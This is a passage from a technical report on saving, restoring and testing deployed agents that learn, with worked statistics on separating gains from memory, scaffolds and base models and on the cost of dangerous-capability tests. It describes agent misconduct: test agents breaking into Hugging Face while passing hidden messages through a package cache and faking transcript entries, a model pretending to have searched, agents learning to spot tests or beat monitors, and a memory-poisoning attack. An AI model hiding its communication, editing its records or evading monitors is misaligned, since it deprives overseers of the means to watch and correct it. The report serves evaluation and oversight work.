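| Instructions | Standing orders, approval rules and workflows | The agent asks for permission at different points |
| Open context | The current conversation and unfinished tasks | The agent loses track of work in progress |
| Tool permissions | Which tools it may use, and for what | The copy can do more or less than the original |
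| Outside environment | Code, files, tickets and servers as they stood | Notes refer to things that have changed or gone |

A snapshot of a deployed agent needs to record where each piece of text was stored and where it came from, as well as the words themselves. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence telling an agent to choose the fastest option even if it costs more. On a web page, this is an unverified claim. In the agent's memory it is a preference, and in a workflow it is a rule that can affect many later tasks. If a snapshot put all the agent's text into one file, the restored agent could behave differently from the original. Information about sources is also easy to lose. On AuthMemBench, a benchmark the survey cites, condensing memories could preserve what they said but lose the record of whether they were a user's own facts, an observation or a standing instruction.

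*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a similar list for investigators who want to reconstruct an accident. It adds random seeds, logs of each change to the system, and the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it.

The operator may not control every part of an agent's state. If several agents share a memory, the snapshot needs to include it along with the agent's private memory. If the agent runs on a rented model, the snapshot can record only the model's name and version, so exact replay becomes impossible once the provider withdraws that version. For example, a saved agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 will no longer be exactly replayable after OpenAI shuts the model down in January 2027.

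### From the copy to a result

No developer appears to have published a procedure for doing this with customers' agents, but it would need six steps:

1. Pause the agent's writing for a moment and copy every part at the same instant. Otherwise the index may point to notes that the copy doesn't have.
2. Remove personal data.
3. Restore the copy in a closed environment.
4. Switch learning off.
5. Run the tests, several times each.
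6. Delete the copy and keep the results.

Removing personal data can change the behaviour that testers want to measure. Suppose an agent's memory includes a rule that Maria must approve changes to the payment server. If the operator deletes that rule, the copied agent no longer has an approver and may change the server without asking. Replacing "Maria" with "Person 14" everywhere preserves the rule, but the operator then has to rebuild the index from the altered text, which may affect which notes the agent finds. The operator can check for such changes by giving the original and altered versions the same harmless requests inside the customer's account and counting how often the outcomes differ.

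A restored agent with working passwords could send real emails or alter real servers, so the operator should give it dummy credentials, along with a record of what the original agent was allowed to do. Zhang and Zhang, whom Chen and colleagues cite, argue that a permission can stop being valid when the agent or its circumstances change. This clearly applies to a copy running in a laboratory, even if the customer's permission to the original agent is still valid.

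### When a test becomes training

If learning is on during a test, the agent learns from the tester's requests and feedback as it would from any other work.

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a copy, using a simulated user who complains about every refusal. The agent refuses the first 50, stores a note that its owner dislikes refusals, and accepts half of the remaining 150. The tester records an acceptance rate of 37.5%, although the customer's agent, which has no such note, might have refused nearly all 200. The error can also go the other way, since an agent that learned to recognise tests, as CodeBot might, would look safer as the test went on.

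Capability tests have the same problem. An agent that gets feedback on each failed exploit may learn to write better ones, so the test would partly create the ability it was supposed to measure. If those lessons went back into the customer's agent, the test would make it more dangerous.

Blocking all writing to memory would make some agents seem less capable than they are. An agent on a ten-hour task, for example, may rely on notes it took in the second hour. The tester can instead let the agent write to a temporary store during each task and restore the original snapshot before the next one. The operator also has to stop scheduled jobs, such as overnight rewriting of memories, and any counters that change how often the agent retrieves a note.

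Agents can learn from their monitors as well as from tests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post in a forum series on learning after release, warns that if an agent sees how a monitor scores its work and learns from the scores, it would in effect be training to get past the monitor.

Developers sometimes use tests for training on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks and making new tests from the failures it had observed. Improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is a good use of saved failures, but a test provides weaker evidence once it has guided improvements, so the developer needs to reserve some failures for measurement.

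### Replaying real conversations at OpenAI

The best-documented replay method is OpenAI's, described earlier, in which a new model rewrites the last answer in real conversations with an older model. This method saves much less than a full snapshot, since it keeps the conversation so far but changes the model. A test of an adapted agent would also keep the model and the rest of the agent's state.

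Williams and colleagues compared replays with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at behaviours whose rate changed by at least half between one release and the next. For the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

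The replays did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed between models, so assuming no change worked well.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2. To find the cause of the forecast errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Because the model and the kind of conversation then matched real use, most of any remaining gap had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5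 instead of 21. The team suspected that it had generated the replayed answers with different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this.

An operator could check a snapshot by replaying last week's requests to the restored agent. If its answers are very different from the original agent's, the snapshot is probably missing something, and its safety results are unreliable.

### Did the models treat replays as tests?

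OpenAI has written that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues therefore gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from real use or a test. According to OpenAI's post on the work, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests. The figure for conventional tests was at least 98.9%, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

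The team also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that the models were thinking about who was checking them. Such signs appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in up to 76% of conventional tests. The rate in replays was much closer to the rate in real conversations.

These results are encouraging for single answers in a chat, but a restored agent would work for much longer and could come across more clues that it is being tested. Its newest memory might be from March while the computer's clock shows June, or a password it remembers using might no longer work. The tester can set the clock back, but will find it harder to hide that nobody is answering the agent's emails.

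### Randomness and a world that has moved on

Even an agent restored from a perfect snapshot won't behave the same way every time. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the temperature and random seeds, but other traffic on a shared service still causes variation. Testers should therefore compare how often a behaviour occurs across repeated runs instead of comparing single runs.

Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files, and investigators restore a snapshot from just before the deletion and run it 20 times without seeing the agent delete them. They can't conclude that the snapshot is incomplete, because an agent that deletes the files in 10% of runs would still produce 20 clean runs about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Fifty clean runs would make that explanation much less plausible, since such an agent would produce them only about 0.5% of the time.

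The outside world is harder to restore. Websites change, colleagues close tickets, and a server may no longer have the flaw the agent was exploiting. Letting the agent use live systems would avoid this problem, but the agent could then cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

In their test on OpenAI employees' coding records, Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second model play the part of the tools. They gave it four aids:

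- the original record, so that an identical command could get an identical answer;
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where many commands could really run;
- a searchable database of earlier commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The team then gave another model the real and simulated continuations of each task and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The team had refined its prompts over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so another judge might still notice differences. The original record also helps less when the agent does something the earlier agent didn't.

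The digital bank Nubank uses a simpler substitute for saving and replaying state. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), its test agents use the live definitions of their tools, but any tool that would change something returns a made-up reply in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and these tests have revealed failed tool calls and a badly configured server. The bank acknowledges that this method doesn't test persistent state or side effects.

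Simulated tools are more useful for testing propensity than capability. Testers can use them to see whether an agent would try to break into a server, but not whether its attack would work, because the model simulating the server may respond differently from a real one. A dangerous-capability test needs a real target in a closed network, which testers can build without recreating the customer's systems.

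### What survived of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark for attacking software through known vulnerabilities, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Chen and colleagues classify the incident as an infrastructure failure, not direct evidence of agents updating themselves. It still shows which records remain after agents have influenced one another for several days.

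METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the two main sources that three investigators had during six days at OpenAI. One was a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent run. OpenAI supplied this fuller set after the investigators pointed out gaps in an earlier set.

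The agents had communicated through a repository that OpenAI used for installing software packages, writing messages in the names of directories they created in its cache. One agent that was running short of budget left an encoded file of its findings there for another agent with the same task and more budget. The second agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Saving the second agent's memory, skills and instructions but not the package cache would have missed much of what shaped its behaviour.

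Some of the evidence was lost on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy in response to a security problem and erased the messages agents had left there in June. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. OpenAI had good reason to replace the repository quickly, but an operator in the same position should copy the old one first.

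The dump also left out other message boards that the agents used, and METR had to reconstruct the times of messages. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made one command appear in the record while running another. All the cases METR saw were small, but it noted that fully successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. A snapshot system should therefore record an agent's actions from outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can't edit the record.

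The investigators could not read everything, so they relied heavily on AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the attack. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR spent roughly $400,000 in free API credits on the investigation and still expected to have missed some errors. Saving every agent's state would create a similar problem, because someone would have to analyze the copies.

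The incident is also a reason to isolate restored agents from each other. If testers run 300 copies at once, the copies should not share a package cache or any other service through which one copy could leave messages for another.

### Real memories and invented ones

A developer could avoid copying customers' data by writing synthetic memory banks, which are invented notes that resemble those of a long-used agent. The 2026 forum post expresses doubt that these can imitate months of real experience. Drawing on an argument by Alex Mallen, it suggests that a developer may be able to match the size of a real bank, but that the chains of cause and effect that build up over months would be much harder to reproduce.

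Suppose a customer complains in March that releases take too long, and the agent writes a skill that skips a slow security check. By May, the skill has worked 40 times, so the agent marks it as the preferred method. In July, the agent tidies its memory and deletes the note explaining why the check existed. A developer could easily write a synthetic bank containing the final skill, but only if it had already anticipated this failure. A captured state contains such histories whether or not anyone expected them.

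The evidence is indirect, but it mostly supports the post's doubts. For example, Jain and colleagues found a gap between real and artificial context. Williams and colleagues found that models recognised conventional tests far more easily than replays of real use, but did not test synthetic memories.

Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. This suggests that an old snapshot of an agent may still be useful, but an agent's notes on a customer's servers contain much more that can go out of date than chats do.

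Synthetic banks still have advantages. They are available before release, when no customer has yet used the agent for months, and testers can share them freely and design them around rare dangers. After release, a developer could run the same tests on a few dozen captured states and on its synthetic banks. If the scores were similar, it could use the synthetic banks for most routine testing. If the scores differed, it would learn what the synthetic banks lacked.

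The forum post also discusses testing saved copies at regular intervals, which it describes as likely to need a lot of resources, and testing without any memories in the hope that the results carry over. Its view of testing without memories is cautiously optimistic if agents learn only through text and can't move too far from their starting point. The experiments described earlier give reasons for more caution, since a few sentences of memory were enough to change some models' behaviour sharply.

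### Deletion and storage

European privacy law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Deleting a memory doesn't always remove what the agent derived from it. Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack, in which the behaviour planted in a skill persisted after the records it came from were removed. Any saved snapshot of the agent may also retain the deleted information.

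An operator could encrypt each customer's snapshots with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer leaves, which would make all of that customer's snapshots unreadable at once. This wouldn't help a customer who wants the agent to forget one client and remember the rest. For that, the operator would have to edit every snapshot or delete them all.

Deleting snapshots after a short, fixed period is simpler but less safe. The operator could keep the old state's test scores, but could no longer compare the state itself with the current one or test it with better methods. It might also lose the evidence of how a problem began. Anthropic was able to discover its April test incidents in July because it still had the transcripts.

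Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation needs them or when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases or handling information about weapons. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under a zero-retention agreement.

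The space that snapshots need depends mainly on how the agent learns. If each of the 100,000 hosted agents has 20 megabytes of notes, skills and index files, a full nightly copy would take 2 terabytes, or 730 terabytes a year. Saving only the changes would take much less. If each agent instead had its own version of a model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, one copy would take 54 gigabytes and one night's copies 5,400 terabytes. Adapters would need far less, because the operator could store the base model once. These figures exclude the customers' own code and databases, which could be larger than everything the agent has learned. For an agent that learns through text, an operator could reasonably save every customer's notes and skills each night, and copy the outside environment only for the agents it plans to test.

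## Separating gains from memory, scaffolding and the base model

Suppose the company with 100,000 hosted agents restores one customer's agent from a snapshot, and the copy solves 60% of a set of exploit tasks, up from 20% before release. The company needs to know what caused the gain, because its options depend on the answer. If the cause is a memory, the company can delete it, and the problem may be limited to one customer. If it is the scaffold, anyone who learns how the scaffold works can build a copy. If it is a new base model, that model reaches every customer.

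To tell these causes apart, the company has to change one component and keep the others fixed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an unusually clean example, because the same model was given the same test in two different scaffolds.

### One model in two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal itself. On 3 September 2026 it published Astra's results with two harnesses, or scaffolds, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

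The harnesses differ in what the model can remember from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness as it was in July, when it discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and summarises long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction).

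ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

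Replacing the Standard harness with the adapter raised scores by 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort level. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one with the adapter. The adapter's true effect may be larger, because scores this close to 100% have little room to rise.

The comparison doesn't show which change mattered more, because the adapter both keeps the reasoning and summarises the conversation. OpenAI had also switched on both settings together in July for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gave no score for either setting alone.

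Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, explained the error in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra's lead is 54.9 points, not 92.1. We would need Sol's score with the adapter on the same games to find out whether Astra also gains more from the adapter than Sol does.

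ARC Prize told The Decoder that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, though it now also reports scores with them. Leaving them out is reasonable for ranking models, but a dangerous-capability test should measure the best performance a customer could get. OpenAI already uses both settings in its own products, so a tester who ran Astra in a harness like the Standard one could seriously underestimate its capabilities.

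### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of components switched on or off, and repeats each test several times. Two components give four combinations. These are invented results for the customer's agent, where "plain" means the simplest scaffold the agent can run in.

| | Plain scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 20% | 35% |
| Full memory | 30% | 60% |

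If the company adds memory first, the score rises from 20% to 30%, so memory seems to add 10 points. If it adds memory after the scaffold, the score rises from 35% to 60%, so memory seems to add 25. The scaffold adds 15 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes last.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages a component's contribution over every possible order:

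- Memory: (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points
- Scaffold: (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points

These add up to the full 40 points, which is the method's main attraction. But the average doesn't show how much the two components depend on each other. If their effects were independent, the agent with both would score 20 + 10 + 15 = 45%. It scores 60%, so 15 of the 40 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value gives half of those to each.

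Suppose a second agent scores 20% with neither component, 37.5% with memory, 42.5% with the scaffold and 60% with both. Its Shapley values are also 17.5 points for memory and 22.5 for the scaffold, although its components don't interact. If the company's limit is 40%, deleting the first agent's memory lowers its score to 35%, which is under the limit, but deleting the second agent's memory lowers its score only to 42.5%. The company couldn't distinguish the two agents by their Shapley values.

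For most decisions, the company should therefore look at the particular combinations involved. Before deleting a memory, it should compare the full agent with and without its memory. To estimate what a stranger would gain by copying the scaffold, it should compare 20% with 35%, because the stranger doesn't have the customer's notes. If the company tests a new scaffold only on agents with empty memories, it will see 35% and miss the 60% that some customers' agents will reach.

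### How many runs this takes

Interactions are harder to measure than single scores, because their estimates combine the random error of all four results. With 100 independent runs per combination, the standard error of the 15-point interaction is about 9 points:

√[(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 100] ≈ 0.092

An interaction of that size could easily be chance. With 400 runs per combination, or 1,600 in total, the standard error would fall to about 4.6 points, and the same result would be fairly convincing.

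Many published experiments are far smaller. *AgenticSTS* (2026) tested agents on ten games per condition. One version without stored skills won three games and versions with them won six, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.37).

The number of combinations also doubles with each extra component. The snapshot list had eight parts, which gives 256 combinations and more than 100,000 runs at 400 runs per combination. Researchers therefore usually remove one component at a time and test again, which they call ablation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says a series of these comparisons is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support. It warns that the result holds only for the configuration from which the researchers removed the component. If they also change the model, prompt, tasks or token budget, they no longer measure the effect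 of memory alone.

The same guide recommends comparing at least three versions of the agent in any test of memory. A useful addition to the usual pair is an agent that gets the raw records of its earlier work. If it does as well as the agent that gets condensed lessons, the condensing added nothing.

### Removing memory from hacking agents

In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of two components in an agent for penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). One component corrects commands the model has made up. The other is a memory that logs each command and whether it worked. The agent ran on GPT-4o and attacked seven services on a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, ten times each.

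| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.3% | 71.4% |
| Correction | 65.7% | 84.3% |

Memory added 17.1 points without the correction component and 18.6 points with it, so the effects are nearly additive and the Shapley value would be a fair summary. However, 70 runs per combination are too few to rule out an interaction as large as the one in the invented example. The log also covers only one attack, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent gains from months of notes.

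*Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents whose memory carries over between tasks. The memory stores patterns of vulnerabilities, general strategies and specific commands that worked or failed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing the memory lowered the success rate from 59.1% to 50.0% on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, and from 31.5% to 22.6% on CyberGym, which asks agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities. On the exploitation tasks in BountyBench, the rate fell from 60% to 40%.

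The CyBench results also show that removing components one at a time can overstate their combined contribution. The losses from removing each of five components separately add up to 73 points, although the complete system scored only 59.1%. Removing the ability to run code lowered the score by 41.6 points by itself. Many successes presumably needed several components, so the same success counts as a loss each time the researchers remove one of them.

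Adding components one at a time can overstate their contributions when their gains overlap. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) tested four parts of an agent's prompt, each on its own and by removal. The gain from all four together was far below the sum of their separate gains, and one part provided essentially all the value.

*Co-RedTeam*'s memory started with material the researchers had selected from security databases and human experts. A separate CyberGym experiment compared four versions: no memory, fixed expert material, a memory that started empty and grew, and one that started with expert material and grew. The versions that started with expert material did better early on. A developer can test this material before release, but not the notes an agent will write later, so safety tests should measure the two separately.

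An agent can also improve because it gets a second try with feedback. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 another attempt at tasks they had failed, with feedback from the first attempt. This raised success by five to seven points. The paper attributes the gain to the feedback, because agents that retried without it overwhelmingly failed again.

### Comparing the effect of memory with the effect of the model

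Researchers have to vary both memory and the base model to compare their effects. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) added components to a GPT-5.2 agent in a fixed order and tested it on 104 web-security challenges. The agent solved 54% with basic access to a computer, 68% with better tools, 77% with a planner as well and 85% when memory was also added. Memory raised the score by eight points, but it was tested only as the last addition, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped the basic agent.

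The same study tested its complete system with three leading models, which solved between 79% and 91% of the challenges. It also tested GPT-5.2 in five systems, which solved between 50% and 85%. The choice of system made more difference than the choice among these three models, although including older or smaller models would have widened the gap between models.

Memory had an even larger effect in a research task. The agent in *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) estimates a battery's physical parameters by running simulations and adjusting its guesses. With a model of 32 billion weights, its average error was 3.33%. Removing its memory of earlier rounds raised the error to 32.94%, and keeping the memory but switching to a model of 7 billion weights raised it to a similar 30.08%. These results come from only eight cases, and the agent depends unusually heavily on memory because it improves its guesses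 over 15 rounds.

### When the full agent is not the most capable one

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested whether an agent scores highest with every component switched on. The study covered all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning, and reflection, in which the model checks its own work. Most of the tests used small open models.

On school maths problems, a model with 8 billion weights got 24% right with all five components and 43% with only tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Memory had a Shapley value of +0.015 on the maths problems and −0.016 on questions that required combining several facts, both small next to the values for tools, +0.194 and +0.177. The differences almost vanished on the factual questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger commercial model, so this may mostly be a problem for weaker models.

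Shapley values divide up the complete agent's score, which on the maths problems was 24%, well below the 43% that the model could reach. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer could similarly underestimate a customer's agent by testing it only as it found it. Cluttered notes may be holding the agent back, and its owner could delete them at any time. If an agent scores lower with its memory than without it, the developer should take the higher score as its estimate of what the agent can do.

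### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, classify improvements that don't come from a better base model. The authors, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, focus on three classes:

- **Inference gain** comes from using more computing power while the model works on a task.
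- **Systems gain** comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
- **Asset gain** comes from things that the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

They expect three more sources to become important: putting models into robots, continual learning, and the combined effects of many AI systems interacting.

An agent's stored memory doesn't fit neatly into one class. Notes on how to use a tool look like a systems gain, and the unpublished results in the memory of Wilf-Townsend's pharmaceutical company look like an asset gain. Goemans and colleagues write that continual learning typically requires changes to a model's parameters, which would exclude most of today's agents.

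Tools that agents write for themselves are just as hard to classify. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added others for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize says such results describe the model and its tools together. Astra used its own ability to write the programs, but once they are saved as files, a less capable model might be able to use them.

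Goemans and colleagues argue that systems gains are hard to contain because, once people know how to build a scaffold, that knowledge "proliferates freely". *Gamma* (2026) gives some idea of how much a good scaffold could help a weaker model. Its harness checks the claims that agents make while controlling a robot. The harness raised the score of a model with 0.8 billion weights from 32.3% to 57.4%, and that of a model with 9 billion weights from 51.2% to 66.0%. The smaller model with the harness scored higher than the larger one without it.

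The harness added 25.1 points for the small model and 14.8 for the large one. Part of this difference came from other changes between the two set-ups. On the 13 tasks where those other conditions matched, the small model gained 17.8 points. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to become less valuable as models improve, and *Gamma* and Liu's results with Claude Haiku are consistent with that. Goemans and colleagues also expect complex systems with many tools to become more valuable with better models, but neither experiment tested this.

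Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the best-known successes, such as Google's vulnerability-finding system Big Sleep, did use models at or near the frontier. The researchers reply that cheap improvements let more people reach dangerous abilities even if the most capable systems stay the same. The reply is sound and gives developers a reason to report a scaffold's effect on weaker models as well as on their best one.

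### When the learning is in the weights

As Barez pointed out, an operator can't reliably delete one lesson from a model's weights. But it can measure the combined effect of all weight changes since release by restoring the original weights, keeping the memory and scaffold, and testing again. This is easy if the changes are in a separate adapter.

*Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared cybersecurity models built from the same starting model in this way. On interactive hacking challenges, the effect of further training aimed at coding ranged from much worse performance to clearly better performance, so the amount of training an agent has received is a poor guide to how dangerous it has become.

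Comparing the old and new weights shows how much the learning added in total, but not which conversations were responsible. To identify them, the operator would have to retrain the model from the same starting point without the suspect conversations. Because training results vary by chance, the operator would need several runs with those conversations and several without.

Retraining a model without certain conversations would only approximate their effect for a product like Cursor's Composer, which can go through about 144 versions in a month, each affecting what users do next. If Cursor left out the security conversations from the first week, the retrained model would behave differently in the second, but the second week's records would still contain users' reactions to the original model.

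A model can also adapt to its scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which is one reason it objected to a harness that discards this reasoning. When a tester removes a scaffold that a model learned to use, the score may fall partly because the model is not used to working without it. The tester would then attribute some of the gains from training to the scaffold.

### Old notes and a new model

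After an upgrade, the hosted agents' new base model has to work with notes the old one wrote. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) observes that the same stored text can help one model and confuse another.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model wrote memories of 48 invented histories, and then both models answered questions from both sets. The measure of retained performance is

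R = (score with the old model's notes − chance) / (score with the new model's own notes − chance)

Suppose a model guessing at random would score 0%, and the new model scores 48% with the inherited notes and 60% with notes it wrote itself. R is then 0.8, so the new model scores 80% as high with the inherited notes as with its own.

With free-text notes, the effect depended on which model took over. Accuracy rose by 9.91 points in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other. Differences in note quality were probably the main cause. In an early check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%. Goyal and Ray attribute 80% of the accuracy lost with free-text notes to information the model lost while writing them.

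Upgrading the search system can cause a separate loss. Many agents find stored passages by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When Goyal and Ray replaced the model that computes embeddings, accuracy rose by 11.90 points if they converted every stored passage, but by only 4.96 if they converted half. The half-converted store caused no error message, so an operator could easily mistake the smaller gain for a weakness in the new base model.

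Memories written by a strong model can also help a weaker one. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a model with 8 billion weights scored about 1.3 points higher on two benchmarks when it used memories written by other models. Larger models gained little or did slightly worse. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents benefited mainly from advice about how to work, such as making small changes and checking them, while specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. A customer who exported a capable agent's notes could therefore pass some of the gain to another model, which would keep it even if the original memory were deleted.

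A safety test run right after a model upgrade may understate what the agent can do, because the agent is still using the old model's notes. Suppose the new model solves 38% of exploit tasks with those notes and would solve 55% with its own (invented figures). A test on the day of the upgrade gives 38%, but the score rises by 17 points over the next several weeks as the agent replaces its notes, without any new release. The company should test the new model both with the inherited notes and with notes it has written from the same history.

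The company can run the second test only if it has kept the original records. When Goyal and Ray had a model rewrite the old notes without those records, it did not recover 90% of the new model's own performance in any of the 48 cases. With the full history, it reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

Storing memories as facts in a fixed format almost removed the problem, since swapping the model that had written them changed accuracy by only 0.0004. Such a store can hold only the kinds of fact that its designers planned for, so it would probably be poorly suited to the lessons about method that helped the coding agents. The experiment also tested only how well small models recall facts, so it doesn't show whether an agent's skill at attacking computers would survive an upgrade equally well.

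## What repeated tests for dangerous capabilities cost

Finding out why one customer's agent has improved can take more than a thousand test runs, each of which costs money. Gao and colleagues' audits, which detect whether a model has changed, cost less than a dollar each. Testing whether the changed system is dangerous costs far more, and developers rarely publish how much. Most of the usable figures come from outside groups.

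### Published prices and durations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes three kinds of assessment in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Developers can compare a new model with older ones within days, because the comparison mostly uses automated benchmarks. They can also test for an ability that experts consider a hurdle to causing serious harm, such as solving problems in laboratory work. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a danger threshold. Simulating much of an attack is "extremely resource intensive", and the Forum suggests doing it periodically instead of for every model.

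Prices are easiest to find for hacking tests. Claude Opus 4.6's best run against a simulated company network cost about $80, according to the blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, which draws on a paper by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The run took around 10 hours, used 100 million tokens and completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

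One run is cheap, but a test suite requires hundreds. AISI also has 71 shorter hacking challenges and runs each one five times, using up to 50 million tokens per run. At the same price per token, those 355 runs would cost at most $14,200. They would cost up to $71,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, which is five times as expensive per token according to the blog post. Successful runs stop early, so the actual cost would be lower.

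Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published the most detailed cost figures in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Its benchmark has 68 problems in pure mathematics that nobody had solved by August 2026. It resembles an expensive suite of agent tests, because a model works alone for days with tools and a program checks the result, but it does not test for dangerous capabilities.

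Each model gets one attempt at each of the 68 problems and has to stop an attempt after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. A full run therefore costs at most $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, and the total cost of all attempts passed $220,000. The solutions to those three problems cost from $363 to $1,384 each, so the original $300 limit would have hidden all of them. Even the higher count of solved problems may understate Astra's mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in the formal language the checker requires, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

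### Why cheap tests give low scores

AISI has measured how much a low spending limit understates a model's abilities in tests closer to real hazards. *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, this was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a company set its danger threshold at a ten-hour task, the same model would fall below the threshold when tested with the smaller token limit and above it with the larger one.

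A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. At the price of the Opus 4.6 run, one attempt using a billion tokens would cost about $800. Models solved around 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and none completed the simulated company network with fewer than 30 million.

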